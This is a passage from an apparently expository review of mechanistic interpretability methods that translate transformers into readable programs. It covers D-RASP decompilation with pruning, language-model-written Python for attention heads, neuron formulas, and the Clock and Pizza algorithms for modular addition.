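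An accurate automaton for this network would make the same predictions as the D-RASP program. The program is the better guess about how the network works, because a transformer has attention heads that can take averages but no state that it updates from one symbol to the next.

### One variable for every path

To get programs like these, Huang and colleagues use the fact that much of a transformer consists of sums. At the start, the network turns each position into a list of numbers, E·token + P·pos, where E and P are tables of learned weights. A head takes a weighted average of these lists and multiplies it by another matrix, V. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the head's output is

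V E (average of token) + V P (average of pos)

The program can therefore keep the two averages as separate variables and put the learned numbers into its matrices. The attention scores come apart in the same way. If Q and K are now the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, the score between positions i and s is

(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(s) + P·pos(s))

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes one select line. For example, A is EᵀQᵀKP in the line that compares the current symbol with earlier positions.

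In the next layer, each head can pass on everything that the first layer produced, including averages that first-layer heads have taken. Each path from the input through a series of heads becomes a variable. However wide the network is, these variables have one entry per symbol or one per position, so a person can read them. The output of a feed-forward layer is an exception, because it starts a new path in the network's own coordinates, and later steps have to make it readable.

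Layer normalisation makes this translation harder. Before each head and feed-forward layer, a transformer subtracts the mean from the list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the parts of the sum, so the division can't be worked out for each part separately. If a constant can replace the standard deviation, the whole step becomes linear and the program's matrices can absorb it. Huang and colleagues prove that the program then gives the same output as the transformer for every input. For a real network, they have to train suitable constants and check whether the replacement preserves the outputs.

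An exact translation is too long to read. With four heads per layer, each variable yields four more, one for each head that passes it on. Giving every variable its own feed-forward operation then doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The number of select lines grows faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The fourth layer needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million.

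For the most-frequent-character task, the translation has 56 lines for a network with one layer and 16,201,616 for one with four. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines. The counts before pruning assume that each feed-forward layer can be split into operations with a single input, which is only approximately possible. Without the split, the paper's formula gives 38 and 331,700 lines. For GPT-2-small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, it gives more than 10²⁶.

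### Pruning and the library of primitives

Huang and colleagues prune in stages, because such a program is too long to write out and prune line by line. They first prune the connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines. They then expand what is left into paths and prune those, and finally prune the pairs of variables inside the select lines.

Each connection has a gate, a trainable number that gives the probability of keeping the connection. If the gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever came through, and since this constant is the same for every input and position, it carries no information. Training adjusts the gates and constants together to minimise

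D(original output, pruned output) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually fits less well. The procedure tries many values of λ and picks the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90 per cent. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts in training.

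The next step replaces learned parts with primitives from a library. Its feed-forward primitives include operations that leave the input unchanged, exaggerate the differences between its entries, or keep only the largest entry. Its matrix primitives include the identity, shifted versions of the identity, and patterns that pick out every third position or the start marker. The procedure tries the primitives in turn and accepts one if match accuracy stays high enough. If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

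Primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest, mostly from heat maps, so the most interesting step can remain unexplained. The program for strings with an even number of a's looks up where the string began and passes that position and the current one to a feed-forward operation. No primitive matched this operation, which somehow works out whether the distance between them is even.

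Substitution can also lower a program's match accuracy. The figure fell from 92 to 80 per cent for a network that finds the majority in each of three interleaved strings of bits, and from 94 to 86 per cent for one of the two networks that count from one number to another. The readable versions of both programs fail the paper's threshold.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a conjecture about length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. Earlier work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program, but nobody had shown that the trained networks contain such programs.

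The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. The network that generalised best was kept for each of 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The networks for eight of the algorithmic tasks generalised, and all eight could be decompiled. The networks for the other three tasks (copying with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition) did not generalise and could not be decompiled. Decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 formal-language networks that generalised and for none of the 3 that did not.

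In two of the three algorithmic failures, the network itself had not fully learned its task. Even at the training lengths, the addition network was right on only half of its inputs and the parity network on 94 per cent.

The five failures among formal languages are more puzzling, because those networks were right on every test string up to length 150. Each network stopped working properly once constants replaced the standard deviations. One of the five recognises brackets nested up to three deep, yet the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A short program for depth three surely exists, since we can change the four to a three in the program above. So failing to decompile a network doesn't show that its task lacks a short program.

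Another of the five networks learned a language in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. According to earlier theory, C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, cannot express this language, so the failure to decompile the network fits the theory. The network's perfect test score fits less well, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy, because other researchers have found strings of this kind on which transformers make mistakes.

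The link between generalising and decompiling also results partly from how match accuracy is measured, since it covers inputs of up to 150 symbols. A network that gives erratic answers beyond 50 symbols is unlikely to match any short program on those longer inputs, even if it implements a simple one on shorter inputs.

### Ten random seeds

The results above use one selected network per task. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training.

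| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct pruned networks | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings of bits | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated number | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

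The link between generalising and being decompilable is less consistent here. At least three networks generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three others were decompiled but had not generalised. However, there may be only six such exceptions among 80 networks.

The last two columns show that networks trained on the same data can yield different programs. Translation into D-RASP removes some of the differences between networks. Seven different pruned networks gave the same program for finding the most frequent letter, because a D-RASP program doesn't depend on which head or layer performs the computation. The copying tasks still gave three or four programs each. Pruning the same network more than once can also produce different programs, as it did for 11 of the 21 networks for which Huang and colleagues compared all the acceptable pruning runs.

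### Two programs from one training run

The clearest case of rival programs comes from copying strings in which numbers may repeat but no pair of neighbouring numbers does, such as 1, 2, 1, 3. After writing 1, 2, 1, the network can't choose the next number by looking up what followed 1 in the original string, because both 2 and 3 did. It has to look up what followed the pair 2, 1.

The program from a snapshot at training step 3,300 does this by adding two sets of scores. One is high for positions where the previous number matches the current one, and the other is high where the number two places back matches the previous one. The total is highest where both conditions hold, which is at the 3.

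The program from the finished network first combines each number with the two before it into one variable, with an entry for every possible triple. With 16 possible numbers, that makes 4,096 entries, not counting the markers. A single select line then checks whether the last two numbers of the current triple match the first two of an earlier one.

Both programs have nine lines and find the same 3. The snapshot and the finished network come from the same training run and are both nearly always right, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism kept changing after performance levelled off.

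Output agreement doesn't support that conclusion. The triple program matches the finished network on 91 per cent of inputs. The snapshot's program copies 99 per cent of strings correctly, and the finished network is right at least as often, so the two must agree on about 98 per cent. The snapshot's program would therefore be the better explanation of the finished network if we judged only by outputs and length. The main evidence for the triple program is that pruning produced it from the finished network's weights. There is also some evidence from the feed-forward layers, which could be split into single-input operations in the snapshot but not in the finished network, as we would expect if only the finished network combines three numbers at once. The strength of this evidence depends on whether pruning can be trusted.

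### Can pruning build the mechanism it reports?

Casper's warning that pruning can create a mechanism, as it did in the random networks of Ramanujan and colleagues, applies to the pipeline of Huang and colleagues. Besides training gates by gradient descent, the pipeline learns the constants that replace deleted inputs, refits feed-forward layers when it splits them, and retrains any matrix that no primitive fits. This retraining optimizes for correct answers to the task and uses agreement with the network only to decide when to stop. The pipeline might therefore assemble a correct program from parts that the network uses for something else.

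If pruning could do this freely, it should also have succeeded on many of the networks that failed to generalise, which were similar in size and often trained on the same tasks. A good test is a snapshot of the copying network at step 1,400, which copied 99.9 per cent of lists at the training lengths, 99.2 per cent of those up to 100 numbers and 81 per cent of those up to 150. A perfect copying program would therefore have agreed with the snapshot on about 93 per cent of lists, enough to pass the threshold. Pruning found no acceptable program in this snapshot, although it found one in the finished network.

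Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three could now be decompiled. For the other three, agreement stayed close to zero once the layer normalisation was made linear. For at least five of the six networks, the task has a known short program that would match nearly all the network's answers in this range, so the pipeline evidently can fail even when a suitable program exists.

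These failures rebut the strongest form of the objection, that pruning can produce a mechanism from almost any network. Pruning could still produce a better mechanism than the one the network normally uses. A network that copies at every length probably contains better components for a copying program than one that doesn't, even if it normally combines them differently. Most of the failures also occur at the step that makes layer normalisation linear, so they may partly reflect how much a network relies on layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues checked this by pruning with the original normalisation in place, and most of the networks still needed a dense set of connections.

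A more direct control would give the pipeline an untrained network and use it to match a trained one, much as in the experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues. The paper doesn't report this control, but it does show the copying network's matrices without the library primitives. These matrices already have roughly the diagonal patterns that the library makes exact, which suggests that the library didn't impose them, although the matrices had been through the other training steps.

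Pruning only removes parts of a network, with the aim of leaving a part that is sufficient to produce the output. A four-layer network might count letters in several heads at once, and pruning could keep one head and discard the rest. A three-line program recovered from what remains would then describe something the network does, but not everything that contributes to its answer.

### Small networks with one task each

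All these networks had at most four layers of four heads, and each learned a single task with a small alphabet. They also used GPT-2's method of marking positions, which most newer language models have abandoned. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied, but they consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular jobs. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, since they work like the copying program. Nobody has yet tested the method on a language model.

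### Transformers trained to become code

Some researchers avoid the pruning problem by restricting the network before training. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces a transformer that a fixed procedure can convert into Python. Each position holds separate variables, each with a limited number of possible values, and every component writes its result to a new variable instead of adding it to a running sum. An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as the value to copy. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head attends to a single position.

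Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly. Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities over the choices and lower a temperature to make them definite, as Zhang and colleagues later did. The final network and its Python program compute the same function by construction, and a programmer can step through the code with an ordinary debugger. The method worked on sorting and bracket tasks, and on classifying texts and finding names in them. Friedman and colleagues describe the results as on a par with those of standard transformers of similar size.

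An exact program can still be rather literal. One Python example uses the same two steps as the D-RASP program for copying a list, but it replaces the rule `k==q-1` with a table. In the table, each position from 2 to 7 attends to the one before it, while position 9 attends to position 0. The table is faithful to that network, but it applies only to the positions it lists, and readers have to spot the general rule and its exception themselves.

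Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer builds on this design. They note that the earlier design's variables can take only a fixed set of values, and that the same is true of Adaptive Transformer Programs, a 2025 variant by Lai-Dang, Kang and Son. The Discrete Transformer uses ordinary numbers, so a formula can replace a table.

The drawback is that the program is no longer guaranteed by construction to match the network, because Zhang and colleagues fit each formula to recorded inputs and outputs and drop variables that have little weight in the final sum. Some attention heads fit neither of the two patterns they test for. They found these heads negligible or redundant on their benchmark, but would have to check again on another task.

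## Programs written by a language model for attention heads

Researchers can use a synthesiser to generate a candidate program for each component of a network, rather than decompiling the whole network. Earlier work did this for single neurons in image classifiers.

### Logical formulas for neurons

A neuron is a single unit of a network and outputs a number, its activation. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that describe when a neuron is active, and noted that this is a form of program synthesis. Their main example was a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Each neuron in its last convolutional layer has an activation at every point of a photograph, and the specification for a neuron was the 0.5 per cent of pixels with the highest activations. The target language consisted of 1,105 concepts that people had labelled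 in the photographs, such as water and blue, and the operators "and", "or" and "not".

A formula's score is its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron, which is the number of pixels that both pick out divided by the number that at least one picks out. A beam search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with further concepts, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same neuron, which covers pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. These scores are still low, so most of the formulas are rough descriptions.

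Some of the odder formulas arise because the target language has no term for what the neuron detects. One neuron seems to detect vertical rails, but nobody had labelled vertical rails, so the search returned "cradle or autobus or fire escape". Without the photographs, this neuron would have seemed to respond to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31 per cent of them do respond to at least some unrelated things.

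Later papers worked on other weaknesses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, so they fitted separate formulas to several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best formula, but that an exhaustive search in the original setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model rather than people to label the pixels, so users can add a missing concept such as vertical rails.

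### From attention matrices to Python

The 2026 paper on attention heads, which Jacob Andreas also co-wrote, replaces the formulas with Python programs and the beam search with a language model. Hayes and colleagues run a model on randomly chosen texts and record a head's attention matrix for each. They give a commercial language model a summary of these matrices and ask it for Python programs that would produce similar ones. Each program receives only the text, not the model's internal values. The researchers score the programs and give the language model one chance to improve them. They then pool all the programs in a shared library and match each head with the program that fits it best on held-out text.

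Some heads need very little code. A program for a head that always attends to the first token could look like this:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

It makes a table of zeros with a row and a column for every token, then fills the first column with ones.

The four models are GPT-2-small, BERT-base, Llama-3B and TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion weights that accounts for 704 of the 1,664 heads. The total cost was about $150, or roughly nine cents per head. Enumerating Python programs from short to long would never have produced these results. A language model directly generates programs that a person might write, and its bias toward such programs acts as an implicit prior.

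### Scoring an attention pattern

Attention weights are fractions, so the paper uses a version of IoU that works on numbers:

IoU(A, B) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ)

Here A is the head's matrix, B is the program's, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. If every entry is 0 or 1, this is the same as counting pixels.

Suppose a text has two tokens and the head's matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). The program above returns the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). The smaller values in each pair of corresponding entries are 1, 0, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 1.7. The larger values are 1, 0, 1 and 0.3, which add up to 2.3. The IoU is 1.7/2.3, or about 0.74.

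That is close to the average score in the paper, although this program ignores everything about the text except its length. The program always matches the first row, because in models such as GPT-2 the first token can attend only to itself. That row contributes less to the score in longer texts. If the head put 70 per cent of its attention on the first token at every later position in a 100-token text, the same program would score 0.54.

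Each row of both matrices adds up to one, which gives the score a simple meaning. If d is the share of attention that the program puts in the wrong place, averaged over the rows, then

IoU = (1 − d) / (1 + d)

A program with an IoU of 0.75 misplaces about 14 per cent of the attention, and one with an IoU of 0.40 misplaces about 43 per cent.

A program can easily score high on a head that nearly always does the same thing. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the first token, the program above scores about 0.82. The score would be the same even if the remaining 10 per cent depended on the text in intricate ways, and that 10 per cent could be the only part that matters to the rest of the model.

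### Fit by model

The abstract reports an average IoU above 75 per cent for GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models in the vocabulary of a small child. The main text gives 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 74 per cent for TinyLlama, but a table in the appendix gives 61 and 67 per cent. The main-text figures mean that 18 per cent of attention is misplaced for GPT-2 and 15 per cent for TinyLlama, while the appendix figures mean 24 and 20 per cent.

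The overall average is also hard to reconcile with the appendix. Even with the higher figures for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, Llama-3B would need to score above 82 per cent for the three models to average 75 per cent, or above 77 per cent if the average weights every head equally. Yet the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate, in contrast to the high-confidence matches in GPT-2. It is safer to treat all these averages as approximate.

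The programs fit BERT worst, with low scores for most of its heads. Hayes and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden words requires more varied and abstract attention patterns than predicting the next word. BERT's scores may also be lower because its tokens can attend to both sides, which gives a program more attention weights to predict. In a next-word model, the first token can attend only to itself, so a program gets that row right automatically.

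Even in the other models, a substantial fraction of heads score below 40 per cent. Hayes and colleagues say that many of the high-scoring programs are not particularly complex. In Llama-3B, a few kinds of program recur across nearly all layers. Many of the heads these programs describe attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else, which the programs may miss.

### Programs borrowed from other heads

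The program that best fits an attention head usually came from a prompt about a different head. This was true of 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 (all but six) and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama (all but one).

The summaries in the prompts may give the language model little information about the particular head. In that case, the model mainly supplies a variety of plausible programs, and the scoring selects the ones that fit. But the same percentages could occur even if the summaries were very informative. If forty heads all attend to the previous token with small variations, the language model will write forty nearly identical programs, and each head's own program will have about a one in forty chance of scoring highest for that head. One test would be to write a second library without the summaries in the prompts and check whether it fits worse.

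The language model seldom infers what a head does by examining that head. A program's origin therefore matters when explaining how the method works, although it doesn't affect how well the program predicts the head.

### Replacing heads and deleting them

In the replacement test, Hayes and colleagues measure the damage partly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16 per cent across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, enough to take a model from 10 to 11.6. On question answering, they could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads before the models got worse at the task. They conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads.

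A model might do just as well without the replaced heads, so the paper also reports what happens when those heads are deleted. In TinyLlama, the programs do no better than deletion until they have replaced about a quarter of the heads. The 16 per cent figure comes from replacing a quarter, so it is poor evidence that TinyLlama's programs do the work of the heads they replace. Some models answered questions slightly better after a few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues suggest may be similar to the effect of pruning.

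Another comparison uses programs from the wrong category, such as a program about punctuation in place of one about position, to test whether almost any sensible-looking attention pattern will do. The better a program fits its head, the less perplexity rises when the program's pattern replaces the head's, so the model does seem to depend on getting roughly the right pattern. But some of that correlation could come from heads that always attend to the first token, because they are easy to fit and the model may also do well without them.

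### Why the first token matters so little

The attention weights in each row must add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as receiving the surplus attention when a head has nothing useful to collect. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first token's value vector, the list of numbers a head copies from that position, is often close to zero, so a head that attends almost entirely to the first token adds almost nothing to the model.

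If the first token's value vector is exactly zero, the head that puts 90 per cent of its attention on that token gets its entire output from the other 10 per cent. A program that attends only to the first token has an IoU of about 0.82, but it outputs zero, so replacing the head with it has the same effect as deleting the head.

This probably explains the TinyLlama result. In TinyLlama's early layers, the most common programs belong to categories the paper labels "initiation" and "anchoring", which suggests attention to the start of the text or to some other fixed point. If the heads replaced first are mostly of this kind, replacing them with programs changes the model in nearly the same way as deleting them.

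Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B (which Hayes and colleagues call Llama-3B) but not TinyLlama. For each input, they picked out the heads with the most attention on the first token and set their outputs to zero. They could zero 8.3 per cent of the heads this way and stay within 1 per cent of the original accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Such idle heads therefore account for only part of the 30 to 40 per cent that programs could replace, although the two studies use different tests.

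Attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is idle. In the four OLMo-2 models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove at most 2.1 per cent of heads when they chose them by this sign, but between 8 and 21 per cent when they used other measures, usually the size of the head's output. Ranking heads by output size would make the replacement test more informative. If a head's output is large and a program can replace its pattern without harm, the program has probably captured something the model uses.

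### Patterns that ignore the text

Replacing each head's attention matrix with its average over many texts is a harder test than deletion. The head then attends to the same positions regardless of the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this to BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and trained a small classifier on top of each altered model for six language tasks.

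Making half of the attention matrices constant hardly affected performance, and making all of them constant lowered it by 8 per cent on average. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for finding names in text was 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with constant matrices, and 0.57 with all attention weights set to zero. A program that just attends to the usual positions, whatever the input, could therefore do much better than deletion.

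Hayes and colleagues don't compare their programs with an average attention matrix. Such a matrix explains little, but the gap between it and a program would show how much the program gains from using the text. Hassid and colleagues' results also suggest that BERT's low IoU scores may matter less than they seem. Many of its heads vary with the text in ways that make little difference to these six tasks, so a program could miss that variation without much effect on task performance.

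Hassid and colleagues' 2022 findings may not carry over to Llama-3B. Their classifiers could learn to compensate for constant attention, whereas Hayes and colleagues alter a model that must still predict text. Hassid and colleagues also found that stronger models lost more performance when their attention became constant.

### What a head copies

Even a program with a perfect score would explain only where a head attends. The replacement test keeps the head's value weights, which determine what it copies. In the upper layers, the copied information already includes the results of earlier heads and feed-forward layers. About 14 million of GPT-2-small's 124 million weights produce queries and keys, so perfect programs for all 144 heads would leave the other 110 million unexplained.

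*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing attention heads and applies it to a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. At the word "gleam" in a poem, one head attends to the line break after "dream". Its query and key weights match the "ee" sounds, and its value weights copy the line break, which helps the model predict that the current line will end too. A program for the attention pattern could capture the rhyme but would leave out the copying. Another head could have the same attention pattern and use it to make a line break less likely.

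A head's attention pattern can depend on computation elsewhere in the model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attends strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of the "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

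Luger and colleagues had already found that this head picks out places that don't belong together. They generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one of them is abroad. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Since the text determines everything that the model computes, a Python program could in principle reproduce this pattern. It would need a table of cities and countries and a copy of whatever the earlier head does. A language model is unlikely to guess such a program from a summary of attention matrices, and Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the head.

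### Children's stories and the year 1776

TinyStories is a narrow dataset, and Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour on narrow data rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of text. For example, one head they studied was already known for measuring the width of a line, but it also links the pieces of long words and years that the model splits up, so the "776" in "1776" attends to the "1".

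Years are rare in stories for small children, so a program that a language model wrote for this head from such stories could leave years out and still score well. The replacement test would not reveal the omission if it used the same kind of text. After noticing the link between the halves of a year, Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had suggested this limit.

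### Rules read from the weights

No independent replication of Hayes and colleagues' results seems to have appeared since June 2026. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative that covers both where a head attends and what it does with the result, and uses no language model to propose explanations. They begin with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as the word "if". They then look for rules about which input features activate each feature in a head's output.

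The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram, such as "if" followed later by "then". Two scores computed from the weights determine whether such a rule applies. One measures how strongly "then" attends to "if", and the other how much attending to "if" promotes the output feature. Checking every pair of features would take too long, so the procedure selects the 100 input features that promote the output most, pairs each with the 100 features that attend to it most, and ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs.

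Other rules describe what keeps a feature inactive. After a Canadian city and the word "speaks", a model might predict "English", but not if the city is Montreal. A person or language model given only texts on which the "English" feature is highly active will never see this exception. The exception is visible in the weights, as an input feature that attracts a lot of attention and lowers the output. Even in the first layer of GPT-2-small, Friedman and colleagues found such absence rules for more than a quarter of the features.

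About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although features in higher layers needed more rules and fitted less closely. A list of 100 rules is much longer than most people would want to read, and it predicts only when a feature is active, so a reader still has to look at examples to learn what the output feature means. The test was also rather easy, because it left out weak activations. Half of the examples for each feature were those with its highest activations, and in the other half the feature was inactive. La Rosa and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the formulas for neurons.

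## Why several programs fit the same evidence

Most of the methods so far can produce more than one program for the same network, for different reasons. Sometimes the programs differ only on inputs that nobody has tried. Sometimes they are the same procedure written in two notations, or two procedures that always give the same answer. A single procedure can also fit several parts of the network equally well.

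| Situation | Example | Does more input-output data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few observations | "first element" and "maximum", when every list starts with its largest number | Yes, if the data include a distinguishing input |
| One procedure written in different ways | a program that stores x and one that stores 99 − x | No, but the programs make the same claim about the network |
| Different procedures for one function | scanning and sorting, or the two programs for copying strings | Not if the data contain only final answers |
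| One procedure that fits different parts of the network | a count of letters that several attention heads could hold | No |

### Too few observations

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified network can closely match the original on familiar data and still diverge from it elsewhere. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. They tested whether the networks chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

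The attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. To understand such a head, researchers often simplify its queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most or by grouping them into clusters. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified versions back into the network and compared its predictions with the original network's. With only four directions left, the predictions were nearly identical on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

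Another simplification made the head attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified network matched the original on everything except brackets nested deeper than in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. This simplification would therefore make us too optimistic about how the network handles new inputs, while the other would make us too pessimistic.

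Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that they trained to complete Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the function. In one model, simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training.

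Running both versions on new inputs and comparing the outputs can reveal all these failures, but repairing them may be harder. Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper brackets when choosing the clusters would help, but they point out that a feature can matter a lot to the network and still account for little of the variation. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), gives an example. In a network that computed one easy feature and one hard one, keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. These are small models, and the simplified versions aren't programs, but a program fitted to simplified queries and keys would have the same weakness.

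### One procedure in two notations

The program that MIPS found for the sum of the last two numbers stores 99 − x where a person would store x. Any value in the network that encodes x also encodes 99 − x, so no experiment can distinguish the two versions, and they can be treated as one program without loss.

A synthesiser can avoid some of these duplicates by putting every candidate into a standard form. L*, for example, always proposes a smallest automaton, which is unique apart from the names of its states. In a general language such as Python, no procedure can always tell whether two programs compute the same function, so some duplicates will remain. It can also be unclear whether two programs differ only in notation or describe different procedures. Researchers have disagreed about this even for adding two numbers.

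### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that such networks might use.

Both algorithms start by placing the 59 numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The frequency w is 2πk/59, where the whole number k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. A network normally uses several circles with different values of k.

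The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the two angles. It relies on identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

which multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. Each possible answer c then gets the score

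Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between a and b, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on the sum. (Lines like these divide the circle into slices, hence the name.) The network still has to double the angle. It can do so with absolute values instead of multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c is then approximately

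Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer has the highest score unless it is zero. On a twelve-hour clock, this would happen with 4 and 10, which are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and for them the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

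To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. They first measured how an answer's score changed when they slightly altered the network's representation of a or of b. The two changes should have the same effect in Pizza, where only the sum of the representations matters, but generally have different effects in Clock. The average similarity between the effects, which they call gradient symmetricity, was 99 per cent for the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent for the ordinary one.

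Next, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores of the correct answers, which should depend on a − b under Pizza but not under Clock. They divided the average spread of the scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A low ratio means that the difference largely determines the score. The ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

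*The Clock and the Pizza* also reduces the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compares all its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. If the paper had tested only the Clock formula, 75 per cent might have looked like decent support for it.

Final answers alone could not have distinguished Clock from Pizza, since both networks add correctly. But the comparison based on a − b needs only the networks' scores, so someone who can see those scores could make it without access to the weights. More output data can therefore help distinguish two procedures that compute the same function, if the data include more than the final answers.

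A pattern in the scores is still indirect evidence of a mechanism. Zhong and colleagues treat the dependence on a − b as the defining feature of Pizza, because the circuits in real networks are more complicated than their worked example. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by running the feed-forward layer on every possible input, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how.

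Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that looked like Pizza and networks that looked like Clock. Some networks may use Clock on one circle and Pizza on another. Many use neither, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones had clearly circular representations.

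### One algorithm or two

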